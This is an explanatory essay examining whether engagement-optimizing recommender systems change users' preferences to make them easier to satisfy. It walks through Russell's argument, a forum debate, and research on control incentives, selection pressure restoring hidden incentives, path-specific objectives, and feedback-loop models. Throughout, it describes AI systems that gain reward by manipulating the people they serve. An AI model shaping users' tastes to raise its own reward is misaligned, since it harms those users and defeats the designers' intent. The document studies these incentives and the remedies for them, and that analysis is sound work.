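# Whether recommender systems reshape user preferences to make them easier to satisfy

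## What exactly is claimed about recommenders and preferences?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a platform, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, or the songs in a streaming playlist. Over 5 billion people used social media in 2024, for more than two hours a day, according to the *Social Media Governance project* from GPAI, an international partnership on AI policy. Companies mostly tune recommenders to raise engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, plays, watch time and return visits. Several writers on AI risk believe that recommenders change what people like as well as predicting it, and that they do so because the changed preferences are easier to satisfy.

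The best-known version of the claim comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell writes that social media algorithms are typically designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He argues that they do this by changing users' preferences, not simply by presenting things users like, as most people would assume: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The platform can then earn more revenue by showing users items they will probably click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and remarks in an aside that he finds it hard to imagine what sort of article would reliably draw committed centrists. Murray reproduces the argument, including the aside, in *Algorithms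 That Change Us*. According to Russell, the algorithm, like any rational entity, learns to increase its own reward by modifying its environment, which in this case is the user's mind. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences.

A recommender can get more clicks from a user whose choices are predictable. If a user clicks on half of all items at random, the system averages one click for every two items it shows, whatever it recommends. But if a user clicks on every chess video and nothing else, the system can get a click every time once it has enough data on her and enough chess videos. Predictability is not sufficient, though, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. "Easier to satisfy" is therefore a better description than "more predictable". It means that the system can get more engagement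 from the items it can supply, because the user's choices are more predictable, her interests are stronger, or more suitable items are available.

### What a recommender does, and what a click measures

*Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah et al., 2021) describes a platform as a set of feeds, each with its own recommender: one picks posts, another suggests people to follow, and another serves adverts. The usual cycle starts with a set of candidate items, perhaps from accounts the user follows or from things that similar users watched. For each candidate, the software estimates the user's response, such as the chance of a click or the expected minutes of viewing. It ranks the candidates by those estimates, shows the top ones, and records what the user does. Engineers or an automatic process then retrain the model on these records, and the next round uses the new estimates.

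Retraining creates a feedback loop. As Knott and colleagues point out, the items in a feed drive much of what users do on a platform. What a system learns about a person therefore depends partly on what it learned earlier. If a user's feed never contains opera, the records hold no evidence of whether that user would enjoy it.

Nothing in this cycle measures a preference. A preference is what a person would choose from a given set of options with given information, and nobody observes it directly. Clicks are evidence about it, but people also click on an item because it sits at the top of the screen, or because everything else on offer is worse. One can write a choice as

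$$c = f(T, M, I)$$

where $T$ is the person's taste, $M$ the menu in front of her and $I$ the information she has. A preference shift is a change in $T$: she would now choose differently from the same menu with the same information. Recommenders set $M$ directly and alter $I$ all the time. So one should expect $c$ to change whether or not $T$ moves at all.

### One viewer, four claims

Suppose a woman watches a mix of cooking, football and news videos. One evening the recommender suggests a chess video, and she watches it. Six months later she watches little except chess. Russell's argument, applied to her, contains four claims that each need different evidence.

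The exposure claim is that recommendations changed what she consumes. It is true if she would have watched less chess under a different ranking, such as a chronological list. This is a modest claim, and it would be odd if a recommender had no such effect on anyone.

Preference change is the claim that she now wants something different. Her viewing history cannot establish this. A researcher would have to offer her the same videos, with the same information, at both dates and find that she chose the cooking video at the first and the chess video at the second.

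Direction is the claim that the change made her easier to satisfy. A new taste can just as well make her harder to satisfy than she was when she liked cooking. If she becomes good at chess, for example, she may find the beginners' videos dull and skip most of what the platform has.

The claim about cause is that the system produced the change because it was rewarded for it. For this to be true, the system must have steered her towards chess because viewers whose tastes have been changed engage more later. If it recommended chess only because she was likely to click on the next chess video, and her taste shifted as she watched, the change is a by-product, even if it benefits the platform.

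If the narrowing of a viewer's interests is bad for her, it is bad whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Optimizing only the next response should prevent the narrowing if it comes from optimizing engagement over months, but would not help if it comes from serving the next click. The claim about cause also makes Russell's passage an argument about AI rather than about media in general, since he ends by asking what a really intelligent algorithm could do with the same objective.

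The chess habit may not reflect a change in taste. She may have liked chess all along and would have made the same choices a year earlier if anyone had offered them. She may have always liked suspense but not known that people narrate chess games as thrillers. Or she may be choosing chess because it now fills her home page, and would go back to cooking within a week if the platform restored the old page. Her taste has changed only if her earlier self, with the same page and the same knowledge, would have chosen differently.

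Each of these explanations would appear in the records as a rising share of chess, and more than one can be true of the same person. An existing taste, new information or a different menu can each make the claim about exposure true without any change in preferences. They can also look like a shift toward more predictable preferences. A system with six months of data on a viewer will predict her choices better than it did at the start even if nothing about her has changed, so better predictions do not show that she has become more predictable.

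### The request for evidence in 2021

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, put Russell's passage to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular subject. The author, Zach Freitas-Groff, did not doubt the mechanism in principle; he thought that in a sufficiently sophisticated system it must happen. What surprised him was the claim that it was happening already. Making people more predictable is hard, he argued, so any gain from doing it would be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He also separated information from preference. Introducing someone to a YouTube channel may make her next clicks easier to foresee, and an algorithm could have an incentive to do it, but her wants have not changed.

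Some invented numbers help show how far the objection reaches. Suppose a viewer would click on an ordinary suggestion with probability 0.08 and on a taste-changing one with probability 0.05. The taste-changing suggestion loses 0.03 clicks today. If it raises her click probability by 0.0001 on each of the next 1,000 items, it gains 0.1 clicks, so a system that counts later clicks can do better by changing her tastes than by serving her present ones. Noise looks like the harder obstacle. A standard test (5% significance, 80% power) needs about 115 million later items in each of two groups of viewers to detect a difference of 0.0001 around a click rate of 0.08. Large platforms have that much data; Russell, in a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, put the traffic of the social media companies at trillions of events a week. But it is hard to trace so small a difference to one suggestion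 among the hundreds that each viewer sees.

Several replies extended the sceptical argument. The user reallyeli saw no reason to prefer Russell's account to a simpler one: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows them more of it, which makes them more extreme in a self-reinforcing cycle. This explanation includes exposure and preference change, and possibly direction, but not cause. Another user, zdgroff, also favoured the simpler account and could not work out why Russell rejected it.

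A user named nora sided with Russell, arguing that the pressure would be strong if human preferences are malleable in the required way and the algorithms are powerful enough to detect it. Nora thought both conditions likely. Both sides agree that preferences change. Russell remarked in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) that people are not born with the preferences they have as adults. But nora offered no measurement of whether a feed can change preferences far enough, and visibly enough, for a training process to exploit.

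SamClarke questioned whether it made sense to ask if a model radicalizes people "intentionally". Training keeps whichever model scores best on its objective, and Russell's point is that changing users is a good way to score well. In reply, reallyeli dropped the word and asked what best explains why training produced this model. Suppose extreme content did *not* make people's views more predictable. If training would still have produced a model that showed people just as much of it, Russell's explanation does not account for the result. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term. Though that answer was only a guess, the question states the causal claim more precisely than anything in *Human Compatible*.

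Only one reply, from Flodorner, offered evidence about a working system. It cited a paper on Facebook's experiments with deep reinforcement learning for notifications. Facebook used a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run value of each action, while a bandit algorithm, the simpler alternative, considers only the immediate reward. To Flodorner, this choice suggested some planning ahead, at least over short periods, and made the concern much more worrying. But the paper did not establish that a bandit would have done worse, and the incentive to change users would also depend on whether the system's inputs had any causal connection to their preferences. At most, the paper is evidence that one platform tried a kind of system that could have this incentive, and it contains no findings about users' preferences.

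Ozzie Gooen argued that if news channels change preferences, as many stories of people transformed by partisan news suggest, then software that steers people to such channels presumably does too. zdgroff replied that these stories were anecdotes with obvious confounding, and that news works through prolonged exposure. To have the same effect, an algorithm would have to recommend video after video, and the clicks on those videos would add far more to its reward than any later change in the person. Gooen also thought that information and preferences are hard to separate. When groups divide over abortion, for example, it is unclear which of the two divides them. This is a fair point, and it applies to the chess viewer, since someone who learns enough to follow a grandmaster game has gained knowledge and quite possibly a liking for such games.

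In the exchange, zdgroff proposed giving one group a recommender and another group none, then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. He conceded that this would not distinguish changes in information from changes in taste, and reallyeli noted that it would not establish cause either. reallyeli suggested instead letting the algorithm choose between an item that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarizes those who do. If the algorithm gave up immediate clicks by choosing the polarizing item, that would be hard to explain without Russell's mechanism. Nobody in the discussion could cite a study that had used either design.

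### How the claim has fared since

Others repeated the claim, sometimes only in part. Franklin (2022), in slides for a workshop on AI safety, stated that recommenders make users more predictable by offering them a narrow selection, and that the resulting changes in preference favour the systems' owners, though often nobody intends them. He left open whether an AI system would have an incentive to intend such changes. Knott and colleagues were more cautious, although Russell belonged to their project (he did not co-write the report). They thought the theory gave *prima facie* cause for concern. Studies run from outside the platforms had given very mixed results, from significant harm to no harm, and none of these studies had properly tested a causal hypothesis. A proper test requires giving different groups of users different versions of the recommender. Companies already do this when developing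 their products, mainly to measure effects on engagement. In *Lately, my algorithm is trash*, Mineo (2026) was still asking Harvard faculty the broader question of whether people shape their feeds or their feeds shape them.

Russell has changed how confidently he makes the claim more than he has changed the claim itself. In a World Economic Forum interview soon after his BBC Reith Lectures, he was asked how AI drives polarization and answered that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data private. He thought outsiders' analyses were suggestive but not conclusive. He then described the mechanism much as before, this time citing mathematical models that he and his colleagues had built. He said users become "more susceptible" to clicking on whatever the system sends next. That wording is closer to "easier to satisfy" than the book's, though he returned to predictability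 later in the interview.

Russell also called polarization a by-product, meaning that the algorithm caused it but no one at the companies had designed it. The algorithm, as he described it, represents each person as a history of perhaps a thousand clicks and non-clicks, and learns a rule for choosing the next item that maximizes the long-term rate of clicking. This describes a long-horizon system, which optimizes total engagement over many future interactions, rather than a myopic system, whose training rewards only the response to the next item or page. Russell took it for granted that the platforms run long-horizon systems, and much of his argument depends on that assumption.

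His most cautious statement is his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), which said that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders manipulate users into being more predictable. He appealed to common sense for the further claim that extreme users are the predictable ones, and said that the companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments to test the hypothesis impossible. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for the Senate's AI forum that December, dropped these qualifications. It listed among the extensively studied risks of existing systems that recommenders gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to turn them into more predictable consumers. He used recommenders as an early case of the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues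 a badly specified objective. He withdrew none of the four parts in either document. The only work that the July testimony cites for the mechanism is a 2022 paper that Russell wrote with Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, which used simulated users.

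## Why could an engagement optimizer gain by changing its users?

For Russell's mechanism to work, a user's later clicks must depend on what she sees now, and the system's training must count those later clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the paper that Russell cited to the Senate, describe the interaction as a loop. At step $t$ the user has an internal state $z_t$, which contains her preferences $u_t$ and anything else that bears on her future behaviour. The recommender shows her a slate $s_t$, meaning a list of items, and she chooses an item $x_t$. Her state then changes to $z_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend on $z_t$ and $s_t$. The rule that produces each slate from the record of earlier slates and choices is the policy $\pi$. Training a long-horizon system means searching for the policy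 with the highest value of

$$J_H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the engagement at step $t$ (say, 1 for a click and 0 otherwise) and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. A myopic system is the case $H=1$.

Preferences affect this sum only through the clicks. No term compares $u_H$ with $u_1$, so two users who click equally often add the same amount, even if only one of them has kept her original tastes. Carroll and colleagues call standard engagement metrics "preference-change-agnostic" for this reason. The sum doesn't reward change in itself either, so a policy that changes a user scores higher only if the changed user clicks more.

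### Two topics and ten recommendations

Suppose a platform has two topics. A user clicks on topic B 60% of the time, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on topic A 50% of the time at first, and each showing of A adds 5 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 90%. A myopic system compares 0.60 with 0.50 and shows B. It faces the same comparison at the next step, so it never shows A, and over ten steps it can expect 6.0 clicks. Always showing A yields

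$$0.50+0.55+0.60+0.65+0.70+0.75+0.80+0.85+0.90+0.90=7.2$$

Compared with B, A gets 0.10 fewer clicks on its first showing and 0.05 fewer on its second. The third showing matches B, and the fourth and fifth make up the difference, so both policies total 3.0 clicks after five steps. Over fewer steps, showing only B gets more clicks. Mixing the topics never helps, because B's rate is constant and A's depends only on how many times she has seen A.

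The incentive also depends on how easily the user's preferences change. If each showing adds $g$ to her click probability, A catches up with B after $1+0.2/g$ steps, provided she has not yet reached the ceiling.

| Points added by each showing of A | Always A, ten steps | Always B, ten steps | A draws level at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.20 | 6.00 | 5 steps |
| 4 | 6.80 | 6.00 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 5.90 | 6.00 | 11 steps |
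| 1 | 5.45 | 6.00 | 21 steps |
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.00 | never |

With a ten-step horizon, the incentive disappears if each showing adds less than about 2.2 points. A longer horizon can restore it, but only if the ceiling is above 60%, because otherwise her interest in A could never overtake her interest in B. Engineers often replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the value of a click $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$. With 5 points per showing, showing A is the better choice if $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.68. At $\gamma=0$ the system is myopic again.

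The extra clicks count the same whether she has come to like topic A or has merely learned which of its videos suit her.

### Which preferences pay more

The example assumes that an interest in A can become more profitable than an interest in B. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why real preferences might differ in this way. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong preference may produce more engagement than a weak one. The second reason is close to Russell's point about extreme users.

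Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, work out what happens if engagement does rise with the strength of opinion. They borrow control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to steer physical systems. Take one user, one topic and one moment, with her neutral point at zero. If her opinion is $o$ and the recommended stance is $a$, engagement is $w\,o\,a$, which is largest when both are strong and on the same side. The designer subtracts $r a^2$ for overexposure and $q o^2$ for polarization. The best recommendation for a given opinion is then $a=wo/2r$, and the score becomes

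$$\left(\frac{w^2}{4r}-q\right)o^2$$

If the designer weights engagement so heavily that $w^2>4rq$, the bracket is positive and the score keeps rising as the opinion becomes more extreme. The full model has many users and topics, and it pulls each user back towards her inner beliefs. Mariano and Frasca prove that even in this model, excessive weight on engagement can produce unbounded opinions or leave the system with no optimal policy. The result depends on the form they chose for engagement, so it isn't evidence that people with extreme opinions click more.

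Users may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a theoretical paper from 2025, compares responses to a platform that repeats the same recommendation. A user who goes on clicking as before drifts furthest from her original opinion. A user who clicks less over time returns to that opinion, but ends up getting nothing from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that clicking less is better in the long run for people who care enough about keeping their opinions. If the user in the two-topic example did this, the platform would lose clicks by pushing topic A, and the 1.2 clicks it stood to gain could turn into a loss.

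### Control incentives

One can often tell from a system's design whether such an incentive is possible, without knowing any click rates. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its reward. In the paper's recommender diagram, one arrow runs from the system's choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another runs from those opinions to the user's clicks, which are the reward.

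They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, under every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}]\neq\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{observations}]$$

Here $U$ is the reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the system would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, with the direct effects of the actual decision unchanged. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, $X$ could be a user's opinions. $U_{X_d}$ would then be the clicks from showing her the usual posts if other posts had formed her opinions. If the expected number differs from what she would give with her actual opinions, influencing her opinions is a means of getting clicks. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward.

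The user's *original* opinions also affect her clicks, but the system has no control incentive on them because it cannot influence them. It also has no control incentive on anything that the posts affect but that does not affect clicks. If a feed made its users worse at chess without changing what they clicked on, the harm would be a side effect, however regularly it occurred.

The path criterion shows only that an incentive is possible. In the two-topic example, the diagram is the same whether a showing adds 5 points or 1, but at ten steps A is worthwhile only if a showing adds 5. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives and that it requires knowing the causal relationships. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes control incentives from intention. A control incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain from controlling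 a variable, whereas intention concerns why a system chose its policy. A recommender could therefore have an incentive to shift people's tastes but shift them for some other reason.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, which come from a separate model of the user's preferences. The system would then gain by finding posts that suit her, but not by changing her opinions. The model must predict what she would click on if earlier posts had not influenced her opinions. If its training data already include that influence, the incentive to change her opinions can return. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own.

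### How selection can restore the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how myopic training, a seemingly simpler remedy, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender can change which people use the platform, for instance by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict, or it can change what a given person clicks on. Either change may raise the recommender's measured accuracy without improving its model of users.

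Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick it up more often than chance. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive just because the task is too hard, so the researchers built two very simple tests in which any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour.

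In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step and is easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the error that the other number's variance would have caused later.

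The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect.

Ordinary training passed both tests, but adding population-based training caused problems. This method runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, agents often cooperated, although each learner's reward and discount factor were unchanged. Population-based training compares learners by their current performance, and a learner that has been cooperating is benefiting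 from its earlier moves. The method therefore favours cooperation even though each learner's own training gives no incentive for it.

The effect appeared even when the procedure compared learners after every step, with no long interval between rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues suspect this happens because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. To check this, they ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. Under specially chosen starting conditions, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time. Without those conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

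One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefits of its actions. This reduced cooperation to near-baseline levels in both tests, though with only ten learners and comparisons at every step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that showing an article increased interest in its topic, and that users whose interests matched the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping did not help. The copies of the environment become less alike over time, so behaviour that suits one population may not suit the next. The researchers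 stress that they built the shift into the simulation, and that their finding is the extra shift caused by selection among recommenders.

Something similar could happen inside a company. Suppose engineers train every version of a recommender on the next click alone, then test the versions on separate groups of users for a month and keep the one with the most return visits. A version that happens to make its users easier to satisfy is more likely to be kept, even though its training didn't reward that change. Moving users to a different version every day would be equivalent to context swapping.

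### Cutting the path through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. They give political beliefs as a possible example. They argue that engineers would have an unenviable task if asked to write down which preferences users ought to have, and that it is better to remove the system's incentive to influence preferences in any direction.

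A path-specific objective counts only the effect of an action on reward that does *not* pass through the delicate part, here the user's preferences. The designer scores a recommendation by the engagement it would produce if those preferences developed as they would have under some default action. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set those preferences: simulate them under a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how they normally change, or freeze them at their present values.

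In the two-topic example, this objective removes the reward for raising interest in A, and the system shows B. But suppose a friend gets the user interested in A and her click rate rises to 65%. The system now shows A because it responds to her current preferences. Each showing still adds 5 points, and she ends up at 90%. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it. Stability is hard to prove, and the user's preferences in this example clearly lack it.

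They tested the method in the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but leaving the system free to build loyalty through good service. This is an advantage over pure myopia, which would also remove the incentive to build loyalty. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. Context swapping seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further.

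On a real platform, no experiment can identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without extra assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person with her preferences both changed and unchanged. The designer therefore needs a model of how tastes develop, but how they develop is still in dispute.

### From incentive to ability

A system may have an incentive to change its users but never learn how. In the two-topic example, data from a platform that always showed B contains no information about the effect of showing A five times. Trying A once or twice would be misleading, because its click rate would be 50% and then 55%, both lower than B's. The system has to keep showing A despite these early results, and its training has to connect the later clicks with the early showings. Carroll and colleagues face a similar problem when they try to predict preferences under a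 new recommender, and they hope to address it with historical data from many different policies.

Noise need not prevent a platform from comparing two whole policies. With 5 points per showing, a standard test needs about 23 users in each group to detect the gap between always A and always B over ten steps. With 2.5 points, the gap shrinks to an eighth of a click and the test needs about 2,400 users in each group, which is still a small number for a large platform. Knowing which policy to test is harder, because a real catalogue has thousands of topics, each sequence of recommendations is a different treatment, and people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, name sparse data and delayed feedback as the main practical obstacles to optimizing long-term outcomes. They consider reinforcement learning,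 which can train a system on such delayed rewards, still largely experimental in recommendation, though *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for long-term engagement and retention on several parts of its platform.

Selecting among finished versions of a recommender doesn't require tracing later clicks to earlier recommendations, because it compares only the totals. But it can choose only from the versions that exist, so at least one must already shift users in a direction that increases engagement, by design or by accident. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation, selection increased the shift only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. At low accuracy, it produced less shift than ordinary training.

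## Can a system that only predicts the next click still narrow tastes?

A myopic recommender, trained only to predict the next click, is not rewarded for changing its users to get more clicks later. It can still narrow what they watch, and perhaps what they want, because it learns from the results of its own recommendations. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that even myopic systems can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in preferences. Whether they do depends on how people respond to what they see, and models of these shifts differ mainly in their assumptions about that response.

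### Narrowing with fixed tastes

A myopic system shows the user the items it estimates she is most likely to click on, then retrains only on her responses to those items. If it underestimates her interest in other items, it may never show them to her and so never correct the estimate.

Suppose a viewer clicks on half the videos in each of ten topics, and her tastes never change. The system tries each topic once, then always shows the topic with the highest estimated click rate, which is the share of past showings that got a click. On average, five topics get no click on their first showing, so their estimates are zero. Any topic that has had a click keeps an estimate above zero, however many misses follow, so the system never shows those five again. Her feed and viewing history then leave out half of her interests, even though she still has all of them.

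An uneven history can also narrow a feed. *Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification* (2021) describes how a model trained on such a history over-recommends the groups of items most common in it. If 70% of the films someone has watched are action films, they may make up more than 70% of that person's recommendations.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the loop for 100 users with fixed preferences. Each item has a utility for each user, meaning the value she would get from it. She knows about 98% of that utility in advance, on average, and the platform knows none of it. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user picks the item with the highest value of

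$$n^{-0.8}\,P$$

where $P$ is the utility she knows about and $n$ is the item's place in the list. She will choose the tenth item over the top one only if it looks more than 6.3 times as good to her. The ranking can therefore change her behaviour a great deal without changing her tastes.

The researchers compared four standard recommenders with random recommendations and with an ideal system that ranks items by their true utility. One of the four was matrix factorization, which uses past behaviour to infer a short list of numbers describing each user and each item. To see whether users were becoming more alike, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two people who have each watched ten videos, four of them in common, score 4/16, or 0.25.

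When the system trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, and then the difference faded. When it retrained at every step, the difference kept growing under all four standard recommenders. Users paired at random also became more alike, most strongly when the system recommended whatever was popular. Users who got less utility relative to the ideal system were generally more homogenized. This comparison does not establish that they would have been better off without a recommender.

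In an early simulated test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training records to correct for the system's influence on them. This made users' behavior less alike and raised their utility. Because the simulation keeps users' preferences fixed, the result supports the claim about exposure but cannot support the claim about preference change.

### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the user's interests move. Her interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and she clicks on it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, which is 50% when $\mu=0$. Each time the system shows her the item, her interest changes:

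$$\mu_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\mu_t+\delta & \text{if she clicks}\\ \mu_t-\delta & \text{if she does not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a viewer's interest is 0.4 in chess and 0.2 in cooking. The system is given both numbers and shows whichever topic she is more likely to click on. Her interest in that topic then changes by an amount $\delta$, depending on whether she clicks. Jiang and colleagues used values of $\delta$ no larger than 0.01, but with $\delta=0.5$ her tastes narrow within a few rounds.

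| Round | Shown | Chance of a click | Click? | Interest in chess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chess | 60% | Yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | Chess | 71% | Yes | 1.4 |
| 3 | Chess | 80% | No | 0.9 |
| 4 | Chess | 71% | Yes | 1.4 |
| 5 | Chess | 80% | Yes | 1.9 |

She would now click on a chess video 87% of the time and would still click on a cooking video 55% of the time, but the system no longer shows her any cooking videos. If she had skipped the first chess video, her interest in chess would have fallen to −0.1 and the system would have switched to cooking, so a single click can determine which topic she ends up seeing.

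Her taste really has changed here, and she has become easier to satisfy, although the system only predicted her next click. A system can therefore affect what people see, change their preferences and make those preferences easier to satisfy, even if it was never rewarded for changing anyone.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item "strongly degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started and stays away. They prove that this is certain to happen under mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item forever. The main conditions are that each change in interest is limited in size and that interest tends to rise when it is high and fall when it is low.

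They then simulated a user with 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time. One recommender, the "oracle", knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five, which makes it a perfect myopic system. The "optimal oracle" maximized long-run clicks by showing the items with the highest $\delta$, the ones that clicks reinforce fastest. Both narrowed the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items, as did two standard learning algorithms. The optimal oracle changed the user's interests fastest by far. In this model, a myopic objective is enough to narrow interests, and a long-horizon objective speeds up the process.

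Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so that a click on one chess video reveals nothing about the next. Their own model, developed at Harvard and Facebook, uses matrix factorization. The system gives each item a score $s$ for each user and predicts that she will like it with probability $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Her true probability of liking it is

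$$\pi=\sigma(s)+\gamma\,\alpha\,r(s),\qquad r(s)\approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is her sensitivity to recommendations and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that keeps $\pi$ between 0 and 1. If the score is positive, she likes the item more than the system predicts, and if it is negative, she likes it less. With $\gamma=0.5$ and a score of 1, for example, the system predicts 73% and the true figure is 85%. The system raises the score to correct its error, but at the new score she again likes the item more than predicted.

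Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the catalogue is varied enough, the numbers describing the user get larger overall at every step and never settle. In their simulations, the user's chance of liking an item moved towards 100% for items with positive scores and towards 0% for the rest. The feed narrowed faster when the system focused on its top-scoring items. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) explain in their summary of the work, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, that even a mild drift is enough for amplification.

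But without the drift ($\gamma = 0$), the system's predictions would be right on average and nothing would change. The formula also makes the user's taste depend on the system's score. If the system wrongly gives chess a positive score, the model implies that she likes chess, so it can't represent a recommender that misreads someone and is corrected by her clicks.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reach a similar result with geometry. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length one, $p$ and $q$. Her affinity for the item is $p^\top q$, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she consumes the item, her preferences become

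$$p_t+\eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q$$

rescaled to length one, where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. They move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. With $\eta=0.2$, an affinity of 0.5 rises to 0.82 after five showings of the same item and 0.96 after ten. An item with a starting affinity of only 0.4 gets to 0.94 after ten.

A recommender in this world only has to find an item that the user likes even slightly and keep showing it, and her taste will come to match it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total affinity lost by doing this, compared with perfect recommendations, never exceeds a fixed amount. If every user is shown the available item closest to their tastes, people with somewhat different tastes all converge on the same one. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse" and distinguish it from polarization because it can happen around many items at once.

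### When familiarity wears off

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing people more of what they like makes them like it more. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, assumes instead that familiarity raises enjoyment at first and then lowers it. His model appears in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026), and he summarizes it in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*.

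According to Knight, a platform that optimizes engagement can go wrong in two ways. First, it may judge new content too soon. He imagines an algorithm in 1978 that tests early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk, finds that few of them engage with it, and drops it before anyone has heard enough to enjoy it. The algorithm predicted low engagement accurately, but the listeners lost a genre they would have come to love. Second, a platform may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality even though its own past recommendations have made some styles familiar and others stale. Its predictions can then be very accurate as long as it keeps recommending in the same way, so nothing in its data indicates that it should stop.

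In this model, some random error in the recommendations improves listeners' welfare in the long run, because they hear overplayed styles less often and unfamiliar ones more often. Too much error reduces their welfare, because the platform loses information about what they enjoy.

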